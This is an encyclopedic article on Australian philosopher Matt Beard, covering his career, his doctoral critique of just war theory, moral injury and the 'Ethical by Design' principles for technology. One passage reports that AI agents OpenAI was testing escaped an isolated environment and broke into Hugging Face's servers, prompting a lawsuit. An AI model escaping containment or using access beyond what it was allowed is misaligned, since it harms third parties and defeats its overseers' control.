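# Matt Beard: Australian moral philosopher, Ethics Centre fellow and broadcaster

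## Beard's career and the institutions he worked for

Matthew (Matt) Beard, an Australian moral philosopher, wrote his doctorate on the ethics of war and then became a fellow of The Ethics Centre, a Sydney organisation that advises companies and holds public debates on moral questions. By May 2021 he had moved to the Cranlana Centre for Ethical Leadership, where he directs the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship, a year-long course for senior executives. For years he was the resident philosopher of *Short & Curly*, a children's podcast from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). In 2018 he and Simon Longstaff, The Ethics Centre's executive director, wrote *Ethical by Design*, a report on principles for technology. He is not the SJ Beard who studies existential risk at Cambridge.

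### Notre Dame and the doctorate

Beard began studying philosophy in 2008 at the University of Notre Dame Australia, a Catholic university, and stayed for an honours degree (2010) and a PhD (2014). The Conversation, a news site that academics write for, lists him as a research associate at the university's Institute for Ethics & Society from 2011 to 2015. It also lists him as junior editor and then managing editor, for part of that time, of *Solidarity*, a journal of Catholic social thought and secular ethics. The World Economic Forum's *Matthew Beard* page and the acknowledgements of his thesis instead place him at the Centre for Faith, Ethics and Society. Most likely the centre and the institute were one unit that changed its name, and he held one job there.

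The thesis, *War rights and military virtues* (2014), took Beard three and a half years, during which he also did paid work at the Centre. He was the first holder of an ethics scholarship endowed by Karl Morris. His supervisors were Hayden Ramsay, his mentor since 2008, and Christian Enemark, who joined at the start of 2013, when Beard's thoughts were by his own account "at their least coherent". Beard credits Enemark with bringing the philosophy back towards the facts of war and military practice. He signed the finished work on 30 May 2014. It criticises just war theory, the Western tradition of argument about when states may go to war and how soldiers may fight. In his view, the tradition had come to focus almost entirely on rights and law and had lost its earlier emphasis on character.

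That complaint makes sense only given some moral theory, which the thesis explains first. Beard's later work on technology and public life draws on the same theory.

Applied ethics is moral philosophy directed at a particular practice, such as war, medicine or design. It is a separate field because a person's role can change what they are morally allowed to do. Beard points out that nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to cheat in an exam, yet many people will forgive a footballer who dives. Military ethics is the study of similar questions about soldiers, whose work includes killing.

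Deontological ethics is the view that duties and rights require or forbid some acts, whatever the results. The word comes from the Greek *deon*, meaning duty, and philosophers usually associate the view with Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Taken strictly, it forbids killing one person even to save a hundred. Some deontologists find this too strict and add a threshold, so that when following the rule would have dire enough consequences, they judge the act by its consequences instead.

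Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. John Stuart Mill's version, utilitarianism, measures outcomes in happiness. Beard uses the two names interchangeably, though he admits that philosophers argue over this. His military example is an air strike on a village that shelters insurgents and many civilians. A consequentialist weighs the civilian deaths against the benefits of killing the insurgents, including the lives they would otherwise have taken, and may approve the strike if the benefits are greater. Beard gives consequentialism much less space than the other families of ethical theory. He believes that soldiers and politicians with a sound grasp of duty and character will weigh consequences properly anyway, though in the opening chapter he states this more than he argues for it.

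Virtue ethics puts character and human flourishing at the centre of morality. In Aristotle's account, a virtue is a settled habit of acting and feeling that lies between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. The right point between them depends on the person and the situation, so finding it takes practical judgement, which requires experience. Someone who does the right thing only from fear of punishment has not acted virtuously. In his thesis, Beard prefers the term "aretaic ethics", from *arete*, the Greek for excellence, because he wants to include physical health, psychological stability, acceptance by one's community and satisfaction with one's life as well as the virtues. On his view, moral philosophy should therefore also consider the harm that war can do to a brave and just soldier.

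### Canberra, the Army and The Ethics Centre

Beard's research post at Notre Dame ended in 2015, and he became an adjunct lecturer, a looser affiliation than a full staff position, at UNSW Canberra, which teaches the officer cadets of the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Matthew Beard* page, which dates from about this time, describes him as a military ethicist with the adjunct post and a new doctorate. It lists one article by him, on the ethical risks and opportunities of enhancing soldiers. According to his profile on The Conversation, he has also advised the Army on military ethics, but the profile doesn't give the date or subject of the advice. It lists the UNSW post as running from 2015 to the "present", but it was written during his years at the Ethics Centre. Biographies from his time at Cranlana omit the post, so he may well have given it up.

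Nobody seems to have published when Beard joined The Ethics Centre. The Conversation lists him as both a fellow there and an associate lecturer at Notre Dame, and mentions a prize he won in 2016, so he held both positions at once in that year or later. Integrity20's *Matt Beard*, a conference biography from the same period, also lists him as a fellow.

The Ethics Centre was already well established when Beard joined. It was originally called the St James Ethics Centre, and Longstaff became its first executive director in 1991, according to the biography published with the Centre's *How can we travel more ethically?* The podcast company Acast describes the Centre's business as advising corporations on how to make better decisions, and notes that Longstaff also co-founded the Festival of Dangerous Ideas. Besides giving paid advice, the Centre publishes opinion pieces and short guides to moral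 concepts, and holds public talks.

A fellow at The Ethics Centre is a philosopher on its team, and donors pay for at least some of the positions. When Eleanor Gordon-Smith became a fellow, the Centre used *Meet Eleanor, our new philosopher in residence* (2020) to thank the donors who had given to the previous year's appeal to hire "another philosopher". She was then working on a doctorate at Princeton, so the job evidently leaves room for other commitments.

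According to IPAA ACT's *Dr Matt Beard*, a later biography from the Canberra division of the Institute of Public Administration Australia, Beard led major consulting projects, did research, designed products and services, and appeared regularly in the media. Some of his media work dealt with lurid subjects. On Vice's *Matthew Beard* page, he asks whether prison officers should let the mass murderer Martin Bryant take his own life, and explains what Aristotle would have thought of getting high.

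*Ageing well is the elephant in the room* (2019) shows more clearly how Beard's consulting and philosophy informed each other. In it, he describes reading aged-care workers a passage in which Rousseau argues that to live is to act and to use all one's faculties, and that the person who has lived most is the one who has most felt life. The audience liked it, as Beard had. He then argued that their agreement was a problem, because if a good life needs the full use of body and mind, the people in their care cannot have one, and nobody will build services that aim at one. At the time, a royal commission, a form of public inquiry, was hearing evidence of neglect and abuse in aged care. Beard noticed that witnesses spoke of rights, harms and fairness, and also of empathy, love and connection. He said that rights and fairness capture the bare minimum that people owe one another, while love and connection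 set a higher standard, under which carers also care about the old people they look after.

In the terms of the thesis, that is a deontological minimum supplemented by a virtue ethicist's question about the good life. He had argued for the same combination for soldiers, and here he applied it to the standard of food in nursing homes. He was also willing to disagree with Aristotle. Opening a public discussion of courage at the Centre on 21 August 2019, he objected to Aristotle's ranking of death in battle as the highest test of courage, arguing that if the society that honours its warriors is corrupt, their courage only makes them more dangerous.

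Technology became one of Beard's specialities during these years. The Army Research Centre lists his subjects as military ethics, moral injury (lasting psychological harm from doing, allowing or suffering what one believes is wrong), cyberwar, torture and medical ethics. The only technology on the list is military. According to The Conversation's profile from his time as a fellow, he was researching ethical principles for technology in general, the subject of *Ethical by Design*. By the time he joined Cranlana, technology was one of his standard fields, along with leadership and military ethics.

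Beard left the Ethics Centre between September 2019, the month of the aged-care article, and May 2021. Philanthropy Australia's *The new ethical tests for our leaders* (2021), a podcast notice of 19 May 2021, introduces him as the "new" director of the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship, and the word "new" makes the later part of that period more likely. The biographical note under his Ethics Centre articles calls him "formerly a fellow" and names his job at Cranlana, but it doesn't help date his departure. The Centre prints the same note under all of his articles, including those from the winter of 2019, when he was still hosting its events.

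### Cranlana and the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship

Cranlana has taught ethics to senior decision-makers since 1993. It began as an initiative of the philanthropic Myer Foundation. Monash University's *Cranlana Centre for Ethical Leadership* describes it as a partnership between the university, the Myer Foundation and the Vincent Fairfax Ethics in Leadership Foundation. Its courses range from two-day symposia for a single industry to a six-day colloquium for executives. Around Cranlana's 25th anniversary, Monash University said the centre had more than 4,500 alumni.

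The Fellowship, the longest of these courses, honours Sir Vincent Fairfax, an Australian businessman and philanthropist. The Vincent Fairfax Family Foundation's *Our Story, Our People* records that Beard's former employer, the St James Ethics Centre, ran it first, from 1994 to 2009, long before he worked there. Melbourne Business School and then Ormond College ran it from 2010 to 2013, according to the same source. Cranlana took it on through a 2019 partnership, according to Philanthropy Australia's *Vincent Fairfax Fellowship celebrates 30 years of ethical leadership*, and Beard arrived at Cranlana within about two years of that.

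The fellowship takes people who already hold senior positions. The Vincent Fairfax Family Foundation's *Celebrating 30 years of the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship* gives the annual intake as 22. Cranlana counts just over 400 fellows in all, so earlier groups must have been much smaller. One recent participant, Deb Yates, was chief people officer of Lendlease, a property company with more than 9,000 staff, when she was invited. She appears in AICD's *How to harness the enduring power of leadership* (2025), an article that Cranlana sponsored.

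The 2023 programme of Cranlana's *Vincent Fairfax Fellowship* consisted of two five-day retreats with online study between them, a reflective journal, one-on-one support, team meetings and webinars on current ethical issues. Fellows learn a framework for moral decisions and practise using it on problems from their own jobs. They also work in mixed teams on what Cranlana calls an ethical change project, a reform that they try out in their own organisation, sector or industry. In principle, this project distinguishes the Fellowship from a seminar. It is unclear how often the reforms last, because nearly all the published descriptions of the course come from the bodies that run and fund it and cover its aims more than its results.

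The sources give only a partial picture of Beard's own work as director. He attends the retreats and writes about them. Cranlana's *Meet our 28th cohort of Fellows* includes his reflections on one, with thanks for putting into words something "hard to convey". He also speaks for the Fellowship in the media, as he did on the 2021 podcast, and interviews its former members in public. Other people share the organising. Cranlana's *Our people* lists a separate head of program design and delivery and a program manager, and according to Cranlana's *Meet the team*, an executive coach from its faculty is helping to design and deliver the Fellowship in 2026. That page also names a former ABC foreign correspondent as program director from 2018 to 2022, a term that overlaps with Beard's. Notices from those years suggest that Beard directed only the Fellowship, in which case the two titles need not conflict.

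Beard was still Cranlana's Program Director on 5 August 2026, when it reported on a conversation he had held in July with Rosemarie Milsom, a graduate of the Fellowship and the new director of Adelaide Writers' Week (Cranlana, 2026). Milsom had taken over after the organisers dropped the Palestinian Australian author Randa Abdel-Fattah from the 2026 programme, writers boycotted it in large numbers, the board resigned and the event collapsed. Beard asked her about leading amid moral disagreement and repairing broken trust. Cranlana presented her answers as a look at the instincts behind one leader's decisions rather than as a formula, which is close to how a virtue ethicist would expect people to learn.

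Two biographies from Beard's Cranlana years, IPAA ACT's and CASE's *Dr. Matt Beard*, are out of date in calling him the resident philosopher of *Short & Curly*. Apple's current programme listing names Gordon-Smith in that role, the philosopher who became an Ethics Centre fellow in 2020.

He has continued his advisory work alongside his main job. CASE, an association for people who raise funds for schools and universities, says he sits on the ethics advisory committee of the National Gallery of Australia and has worked with the boards and executive teams of large companies. IPAA ACT says he contributed to national policy on AI ethics but does not name the policy.

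He also speaks for hire through the agency Booked Out, which lists him as a speaker, broadcaster and facilitator. His profile there is undated, but it mentions a keynote from 2018 and does not mention Cranlana, so it probably describes his last years at The Ethics Centre. His listed topics include parenting, pop culture, veterans' issues and masculinity, but not technology. The consulting projects that IPAA ACT credits to him were part of his job at The Ethics Centre, not a consultancy of his own, and in August 2026 he held a title at Cranlana.

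## Character and rights in war: the doctorate and early military ethics

Beard's thesis criticises just war theory, a tradition whose supporters reject both the pacifist view that nothing can justify a war and the political realist view that moral judgements have no bearing on relations between states. They usually divide the subject into rules for going to war and rules for fighting. The rules for going to war require a just cause, a right intention, a legitimate authority, benefits in proportion to the harm, some prospect of success, and no better alternative. A war that fails any of these conditions is unjust. The rules for fighting require soldiers to aim only at legitimate targets and to use no more force than the objective needs.

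Beard accepts most of this, but he objects that the theory gave up character for rights and law. He thinks that change left modern writers with little to say about how soldiers see themselves, why some commit atrocities, or what harm veterans bring home. He therefore argues that philosophers should restore virtue to the theory while keeping rights.

### How virtue dropped out of the theory

The model for this complaint is Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. MacIntyre imagines a society that kills or jails its scientists, burns most of their books, and later uses their vocabulary without understanding it. He thought modern moral language was in that condition. Beard applies the claim more narrowly, to military ethics.

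For Augustine, the first major figure in Beard's history, the real evils of war were states of mind such as cruelty and the lust for power, more than the deaths. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas discussed war under the heading of charity and asked which virtues soldiers and commanders need. The focus moved from character to law when later writers wanted rules that courts could enforce. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius separated what the law of nations leaves unpunished from what a good person would do. In *Virtuous soldiers*, a journal article from the same year as his thesis, Beard (2014) illustrates this distinction with a line that Grotius took from Seneca. When one character claims that no law protects captives, Agamemnon answers that shame forbids what the law permits. Michael Walzer later revived just war theory with *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and based it explicitly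 on human rights.

This history alone doesn't prove that writers were wrong to drop virtue. Beard grants that they had at least one good reason, which is that vice is hard to prove in court. The decline was also uneven. After the Second World War, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe still condemned Harry Truman's use of the atomic bomb, and Beard reads her as objecting partly to a failure of prudence.

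His better evidence is that rights theorists keep falling back on character. Walzer argues that soldiers should accept extra danger to spare civilians, and he cites Albert Camus's view that nobody may kill who is not willing to die. In a conference paper, *The trouble with rights*, Beard (2013) made a similar point about sacrifice. People praise soldiers for it on memorial days, but a theory of rights does not easily explain why a soldier should risk his life for somebody else's, or why enemies should forgive each other for the sake of peace. A rights theorist can answer the first part, because civilians' immunity may itself give soldiers a duty of care. Forgiveness is harder to explain, because it is difficult to see who could have a right to it.

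### Intention, rights and enforcement

The main philosophical argument is about intention. Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides are morally permitted to kill one another, whichever side is in the right. Jeff McMahan, a prominent critic of Walzer, thinks this is true only of soldiers with a just cause. Beard objects that both views make the morality of a killing depend on the moral standing of the people involved, which soldiers often cannot know.

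Beard borrows a case from Paul Berghaus and Nathan Cartagena. A driver approaching an American checkpoint in Baghdad ignored signs, shouted orders, a warning shot and a row of spikes. Sergeant Taylor, fearing a car bomb, ordered Corporal Sanchez to fire. The car held no weapons, and the bullets killed the driver's fourteen-year-old son. Beard thinks both soldiers acted permissibly, because they meant to protect the checkpoint. He relies on double effect, the doctrine that allows some harms people foresee but do not intend. His strict version forbids soldiers to intend even an enemy's death.

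Character matters because people form intentions from motives, which come partly from settled dispositions. A soldier who habitually panics under pressure is therefore partly to blame for what he decides in a panic. Beard also discusses the video of a 2007 American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. He assumes for the sake of argument that the crew had a right to fire, but they laughed and hoped aloud that a wounded man would reach for a weapon so that they could shoot him again. Anyone who considers only whose rights they violated will miss what was wrong with how they acted.

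A rights theorist could agree with all of that and still judge the act and the crew separately. Beard answers with a second case. In December 2012, South Sudanese soldiers shot down a United Nations helicopter, killing everyone aboard. They said they had mistaken it for a rebel supply flight after checking with the UN mission, though the UN Secretary-General said the aircraft was clearly marked. Beard argues that if the soldiers were telling the truth, the deaths were a tragedy but not an injustice, even though the victims had done nothing to forfeit their rights.

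He is not quite consistent here. He has already said that nobody is wronged unless somebody does wrong, yet he now allows that blameless men wronged the people aboard, in a sense. The cases are good support for the view that blame depends on intention and that intention stems from character. They are weaker support for the view that rights are a side issue in deciding whom a soldier may kill.

Beard keeps rights in his account, and he wants them to be absolute. They protect each individual from being used for other people's purposes, and they apply in every country. He accepts the objection that courts can enforce rules but not virtues, and he answers it with rights. If vice alone were a crime, and could be proved, every soldier who fired in fury at the man who had just shot his friend could be prosecuted. A court can more easily establish whether the dead were combatants. Thinking about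 rights also makes a soldier consider his victim. If he strikes a civilian with his rifle, he has wronged that person as well as fallen short of his own ideals.

This separates the role of law from that of virtue, which seems right, but it leaves a gap in Beard's own theory. On his strict view, a soldier is right to shoot to stop an attacker but wrong to shoot to kill him, though the two acts may look the same to an observer. No court could reliably enforce that distinction, so the army would have to depend on the soldier's character.

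### Soldiers, commanders and political leaders

Beard draws on Aquinas for the virtues that each role needs. Soldiers need courage above all, which means holding to what reason shows to be good despite the danger of death. This requires some idea of the good they are risking their lives for, so Beard suggests that soldiers have to think about whether their side's cause is just. A soldier who never does so may act without injustice, but he cannot act with courage in the full sense. This is a demanding standard, and Beard quotes in the thesis the philosopher Nancy Sherman's remark that a soldier's life offers poor conditions for reflecting on the causes of a war.

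Commanders need prudence, the practical judgement to choose well between courses of action. Political leaders need it too, as Beard shows with an example from McMahan. A country facing invasion can save itself only by stationing troops in a small neighbour, which refuses. McMahan thinks attacking the neighbour might be justified as the lesser evil. Beard asks how a leader would know that he faced such a choice. No rule will identify every such case, so the leader needs the skill to notice what matters, including how the order will affect the character of those who carry it out.

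Beard takes his most demanding position on what Walzer calls a supreme emergency. Walzer holds that when a whole community faces imminent destruction, its leaders may order even deliberate attacks on civilians, but must carry the guilt afterwards. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. Beard replies that the same reasoning would let a government massacre its own citizens. He says a leader should refuse to order such attacks and accept martyrdom, even if the community perishes.

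That conclusion depends on the premise that a person's own moral character matters more than anything else he could save. Beard admits that this is controversial and sets the debate aside. But unlike a martyr, who gives up his own life, this leader would be giving up the lives of millions of other people, most of whom never agreed to it. Beard could instead argue that the leader should refuse because the innocent have an absolute right not to be killed, which is a better reason than the state of the leader's soul.

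### Atrocity and the warrior's identity

Sherman and another philosopher, Shannon French, both taught future officers at the US Naval Academy and looked for traits that would keep soldiers from committing atrocities. Sherman proposes empathy. Beard thinks it protects civilians better than enemies, because a soldier who imagines the mind of a cruel opponent may want to kill him all the more. He also doubts that brief training can teach anyone to balance anger and empathy.

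French relies on a code of honour that warriors develop and police among themselves. Beard worries about what happens when the group's values are bad. In seventeenth-century Japan, a samurai's retainer illegally killed himself to follow his dead lord, and the authorities executed the retainer's children. Honour can also cause atrocities. Sherman interprets American troops' killing of 24 civilians at Haditha, Iraq, in 2005 as revenge for a comrade killed by a roadside bomb.

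Beard proposes that soldiers hold on to who they are at home. A soldier who asks what his children would think has a standard that doesn't depend on his unit. Beard considers opening military codes to outside scrutiny, but prefers to let soldiers keep developing their own while their teachers add admirable civilians to the role models. He supports his proposal mostly with examples from literature. Shakespeare's Coriolanus gives up his revenge on Rome when his mother, wife and son kneel to him, and Achilles returns Hector's body when Hector's father reminds him of his own father. These scenes illustrate the idea well, but they are weak evidence that it would prevent a massacre.

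They also bear on a general objection to virtue ethics. Situationists hold that circumstances govern conduct more than character does. They cite experiments in which small changes, such as being in a hurry, affected how readily people helped a stranger. Some of Beard's material supports this view. He borrows the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay's idea of a "berserk state", in which soldiers lose all restraint, and the triggers Shay lists are events: betrayal by a leader, the death of a friend, being surrounded. Beard accepts that many soldiers are probably at risk. Recovery also seems to depend on circumstances, since Achilles relents only when the elderly Priam comes to his tent.

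A defender of virtue could reply that the old man's plea works only on someone who already loves his father. That is plausible, but it means that armies have to arrange such reminders as well as train character. The objection is strongest against Beard's suggestion that virtues can guarantee that soldiers will do their duty. It is weaker against his overall position, because he says that nobody should rely on virtue alone to govern conduct.

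### Moral injury

Soldiers who do terrible things often suffer for them, which gives Beard another reason to care about preventing such acts. He distinguishes post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from moral injury and draws a causal diagram for each.

In Beard's account, PTSD begins with a threat to the safety of a soldier or someone the soldier loves. The soldier stays on guard afterwards, which is reasonable for a while. If he cannot reconcile the experience with his other beliefs, it returns in memories and nightmares. Meanwhile, because he is constantly alert, he comes to believe that nowhere is safe, so he avoids reminders, feels helpless and cut off, and becomes even more alert.

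Moral injury also begins with a shock, changes how the person judges things and leaves him with conflicting beliefs, but the shock is moral. Shay describes it as a betrayal of what's right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues include doing, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. A soldier can therefore have a moral injury without having done anything wrong.

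The distinction matters for treatment. The standard American psychiatric manual lists guilt, shame and distorted blame among the symptoms of PTSD. Beard points out that guilt may be accurate, in which case a therapist who treats it as a faulty thought has misunderstood the patient. Other soldiers feel guilty because they confuse causing a death with being morally to blame for it, and philosophy might help them. Beard acknowledges that moral injury is not a widely accepted diagnosis, and since guilt is also a symptom of PTSD, the two conditions must be hard to tell apart in practice.

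Beard brings the same concern for the person who acts to the ethics of torture. Lawyers argue over whether a given treatment is painful enough to count as torture, and Beard thinks this distracts from what interrogation does to the interrogator. Even if a terrorist had forfeited his right not to be tortured, torturing him might still be wrong, because the work can give the torturer traits that make him unfit for ordinary life. Beard concedes that someone who tortured once, reluctantly, might escape this harm. His argument is therefore strong against torture as a policy but weaker against its use in a single desperate case, where he still needs to appeal to an absolute right not to be tortured.

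Beard's early work also covered military technology, where his interest was in its effect on the person operating it. In the thesis, the weapon most relevant to character is the drone. Beard cites Laurie Calhoun's argument that people who kill by remote control resemble assassins, because their victims' suffering is not real to them, and that those who stay in the job grow numb to protect themselves. He replies that the numbness cannot last, and notes reports that drone operators were developing PTSD at the same rate as soldiers in combat. He says this confirms Calhoun's point, but it fits his own reply better, since people who felt nothing would be unlikely to fall ill. Because drone pilots work thousands of kilometres from the fighting, the harm sounds more like moral injury, as Beard defines it, than PTSD.

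### Teaching virtue to soldiers

Corporal Sanchez, who fired on the car in Baghdad, asked why he felt so guilty if the Army said he had done the right thing. Beard uses the question to criticise military education. The investigation found that Sanchez had broken no rule, but this didn't help him decide whether he was still a good man. Beard suggests that he could ask whether he had acted prudently, courageously and from a desire to do good. If he had, he might in time see the boy's death as a terrible outcome that didn't make him a bad person.

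Don Carrick, who writes on military ethics education, recommends nearly the opposite. Soldiers grow up learning not to kill, and then the army tells them to. Carrick would teach soldiering as a separate role with its own morality, to protect soldiers from what he calls "moral schizophrenia". Beard thinks this makes the split worse, because soldiers bring their habits and guilt home whatever their instructors told them about roles. He would rather train virtues that are valued in families as much as in platoons.

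He proposes borrowing four things from the liberal arts, the broad education in literature, history and philosophy that some universities offer:

- **Several disciplines, above all psychology.** Soldiers should learn in advance about guilt, shame and the wish for revenge. They should also know that losing control of one's bowels in combat is a normal reflex and no sign of cowardice.
- **Tradition.** History and literature supply people to imitate.
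- **Critical thinking.** Students should ask whether a famous warrior such as Achilles deserves imitation at all.
- **A view of life as a whole.** Soldiers should test what the military asks of them against everything else they value.

Beard reports no trial of such a course, so its effect on conduct or moral injury is a matter of argument. He leaves open where it would be taught and expects it to lengthen training. It would also make soldiers more willing to refuse an order, which he counts in its favour.

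## Who answers for technology, and the principles of "Ethical by Design"

Beard's early writing on technology was about weapons and the people who operate them. In *Ethical by Design* (September 2018), he and Longstaff widened the subject to everything people make. The report offers one set of principles for algorithms, synthetic biology, weapons and wheelbarrows. They think headline subjects such as nuclear power and killer robots already get the best moral reflection. The Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs knew they faced a moral choice, but people who design a news feed or a phone game often don't realise they face one, and the report is mainly for them. On The Ethics Centre's 2018 web page introducing the report, Beard blames many of the technology industry's scandals on people who lack the training to see the whole ethical picture.

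### Why tools are not neutral

Beard and Longstaff use "techno-logic" to mean seeing the world as something to measure, control and use. They take the idea from Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, twentieth-century thinkers who treated technology as a habit of mind as well as a collection of machines. They credit this habit with much of the rise in living standards. It becomes dangerous when people apply it to things whose value doesn't lie in their usefulness, above all to other people.

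Beard and Longstaff give the example of a 2014 study in which researchers changed how many positive or negative posts Facebook users saw and found that this could influence their moods. The researchers did not screen the users for mental health problems or debrief them afterwards. Beard and Longstaff ask whether techno-logic had blinded the people in charge to what was wrong with this.

"Ethical by Design" also rejects the view that technology is neutral until somebody uses it, a view it finds in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." It argues that holding a gun changes how a person sees the world, so that other people become possible targets and the choice becomes whether to shoot. It adds that making a gun implies that killing is sometimes acceptable. This is not the paper's best argument, since a defender of neutrality can reply that those values belong to the maker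 and the holder, and that anyone holding any tool can choose whether to use it.

Affordances give Beard and Longstaff a better argument against neutrality. An affordance is a feature of an object that invites, allows, discourages or prevents a use. They borrow a list of six kinds from Jenny Davis and James Chouinard. A doorbell requests that visitors ring, though they could still knock. A cash machine demands a PIN. A chair with lumbar support encourages good posture, and tiny text discourages people from unsubscribing from a mailing list. A password refuses entry to anyone who lacks it, while a car allows a range of speeds. A park bench that nobody can lie on is hard to call neutral, because it keeps homeless people from sleeping there whatever the person who installed it believes.

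"Ethical by Design" argues that designers share responsibility for what people do with their products. Beard and Longstaff go further when they discuss guns, calling it a red herring to focus on the person who does the killing. This overstates their position, because they later hold users responsible for a great deal.

### Designer, user and machine

Designers cannot fix in advance what a product is for. The philosopher Nolen Gertz gives the example of a small child with a fork, who may throw it, chew it or drum with it before learning to eat with it. Beard and Longstaff accept his point that purpose emerges in use, and add that affordances limit the options. They describe three stages:

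- Proposing: designers choose a problem to solve and build their intentions into the product's features.
- Mediating: a user encounters those features and works out what they make easy, hard or impossible.
- Purposing: the user decides what to do with the product, which may be something the designers never meant.

Designers are responsible for the goal they chose, the values they built in, and how open they left the product to abuse. They are also responsible for nudges, which are features that steer people's choices, often unnoticed. Users are responsible for how they respond to these design choices and for any new purpose they give the product. If a man misses a job interview because he was playing a video game, Beard and Longstaff say the fault is his, unless the designers were trying to influence him subconsciously. That exception may be broader than it looks, because Beard and Longstaff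 list a streaming service that cues up the next video as a subtle nudge, and many apps work the same way.

A machine can be causally responsible for a harm, meaning that it brought the harm about, but Beard and Longstaff say no technology is morally responsible. Moral responsibility, which means being open to blame or praise, requires the ability to determine one's own course of action and to have acted differently. They say a machine would need superhuman intelligence, a conscience, the ability to act against its instincts, and even mortality to acquire this. These requirements are stricter than their argument needs. People blame one another without having superhuman intelligence, and it is hard to see why an immortal being couldn't do wrong.

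"Ethical by Design" raises the practical concern that blaming machines lets people avoid responsibility. It cites Hannah Arendt, who argued that people commit great evils by thinking of themselves as cogs in a system. A company that splits a product among small teams risks encouraging the same attitude, because each team can assume another is handling the ethics.

Beard and Longstaff conclude from this that whenever technology is used wrongfully, some person or group is to blame, because somebody could have prevented it. That is nearly true by definition for deliberate misuse, since at least the user did wrong, but it doesn't hold for every harm. They concede that designers are not to blame for unforeseeable uses or effects. If such an effect injures a customer who followed the instructions, nobody is to blame, because the designer could not have known, the customer did nothing wrong, and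 a machine can't be blamed. Beard had already accepted a similar outcome in his thesis, where he called the deaths in the South Sudan helicopter case a possible tragedy without injustice.

When a product causes unexpected harm, designers still have a duty to update or recall it quickly, so not having foreseen the harm should excuse them only the first time. If they can no longer look after the product, they must hand it to somebody who can, or else shut it down or warn people away, as lifeguards do at an unpatrolled beach.

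A lawsuit filed eight years after the report concerns the same excuse, though the comparison is not Beard's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Beard and Longstaff would agree with Bonta, who rejected the idea that anyone could "pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses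 OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* for The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor argument that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem, because a company can anticipate a problem that its whole industry knows about. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that nobody could have predicted how the agents would get in, because they used a previously unknown vulnerability.

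Beard and Longstaff don't say whether a designer must be able to foresee the particular harm or only the kind of harm. Foreseeing the kind of harm seems enough for anyone testing software that can attack computer networks. If so, Bonta has a strong case, provided he can prove the warnings. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents before the attack bear on what it could have foreseen. OpenAI also built and ran the agents itself, so no outside user shares the responsibility.

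### The principles

The governing principle is "ought before can". Before designers ask whether they can build something, they should ask why anyone would want it to exist. Seven others follow:

- Non-instrumentalism: people, and other things valuable in themselves, should benefit from a design and never be mere parts of it.
- Self-determination: leave everyone whom the design affects as free as possible, including people who don't use it.
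- Responsibility: anticipate all possible uses and design for them.
- Net benefit: do more good than harm, and reduce the harm even then.
- Fairness: treat like cases alike and different cases differently.
- Accessibility: design for the most vulnerable user.
- Purpose: solve a genuine problem, and be honest about what the product can do.

Beard (2019) presented seven principles in the conference talk *How to build good technology*. The Ethics Centre now counts eight, presumably because it includes the governing principle.

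Beard and Longstaff reached their list of principles through reflective equilibrium, a method of comparing judgements from different moral theories and adjusting them until they fit together. The principle of non-instrumentalism comes from Kant, and net benefit reflects consequentialism.

Two products show how technology can break the principles. Websites used Google's reCaptcha test to check that visitors were human by asking them to retype words or pick out pictures. Most visitors didn't know their answers were also training AI, so the system was using them as components. The French company Carmat made an artificial heart that fitted 86% of men but only 20% of women, which is an accessibility problem.

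### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives by keeping them off the battlefield, and save civilians too if the machines make better decisions. Beard and Longstaff set these possible benefits against what philosophers call the accountability gap. If a robot kills the wrong person, the robot can't be morally responsible, and it may be unclear who is. The gap is awkward for their claim that some person is always to blame, because if that were true, the only difficulty would be finding that person.

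The usual proposal is to have a human arbiter approve every lethal act, as the pilot of an armed drone does. This identifies someone for investigators, but the arbiter is responsible only if he has the time and information to judge each case and the power to refuse. A soldier who approves a machine's targets every few seconds would take the blame with little control. Beard and Longstaff also return to Camus here. If nobody may kill who is not also willing to die, a pilot who fires from another continent has the same problem as the robot's owner. The alternative is to apply the governing principle and not build the weapons, though that gives up any lives they would have saved.

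### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Beard and Longstaff report that it was about 60% accurate regardless of race, but that it tended to overestimate the risk from black offenders and underestimate the risk from white ones. They add that equal accuracy and equal error across races are mathematically incompatible.

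The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that a slightly different conflict exists, between error rates and predictive value, which is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders.

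| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 35 | 14 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless people flagged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, though nobody programmed the tool to treat the groups differently. Some gap will appear whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

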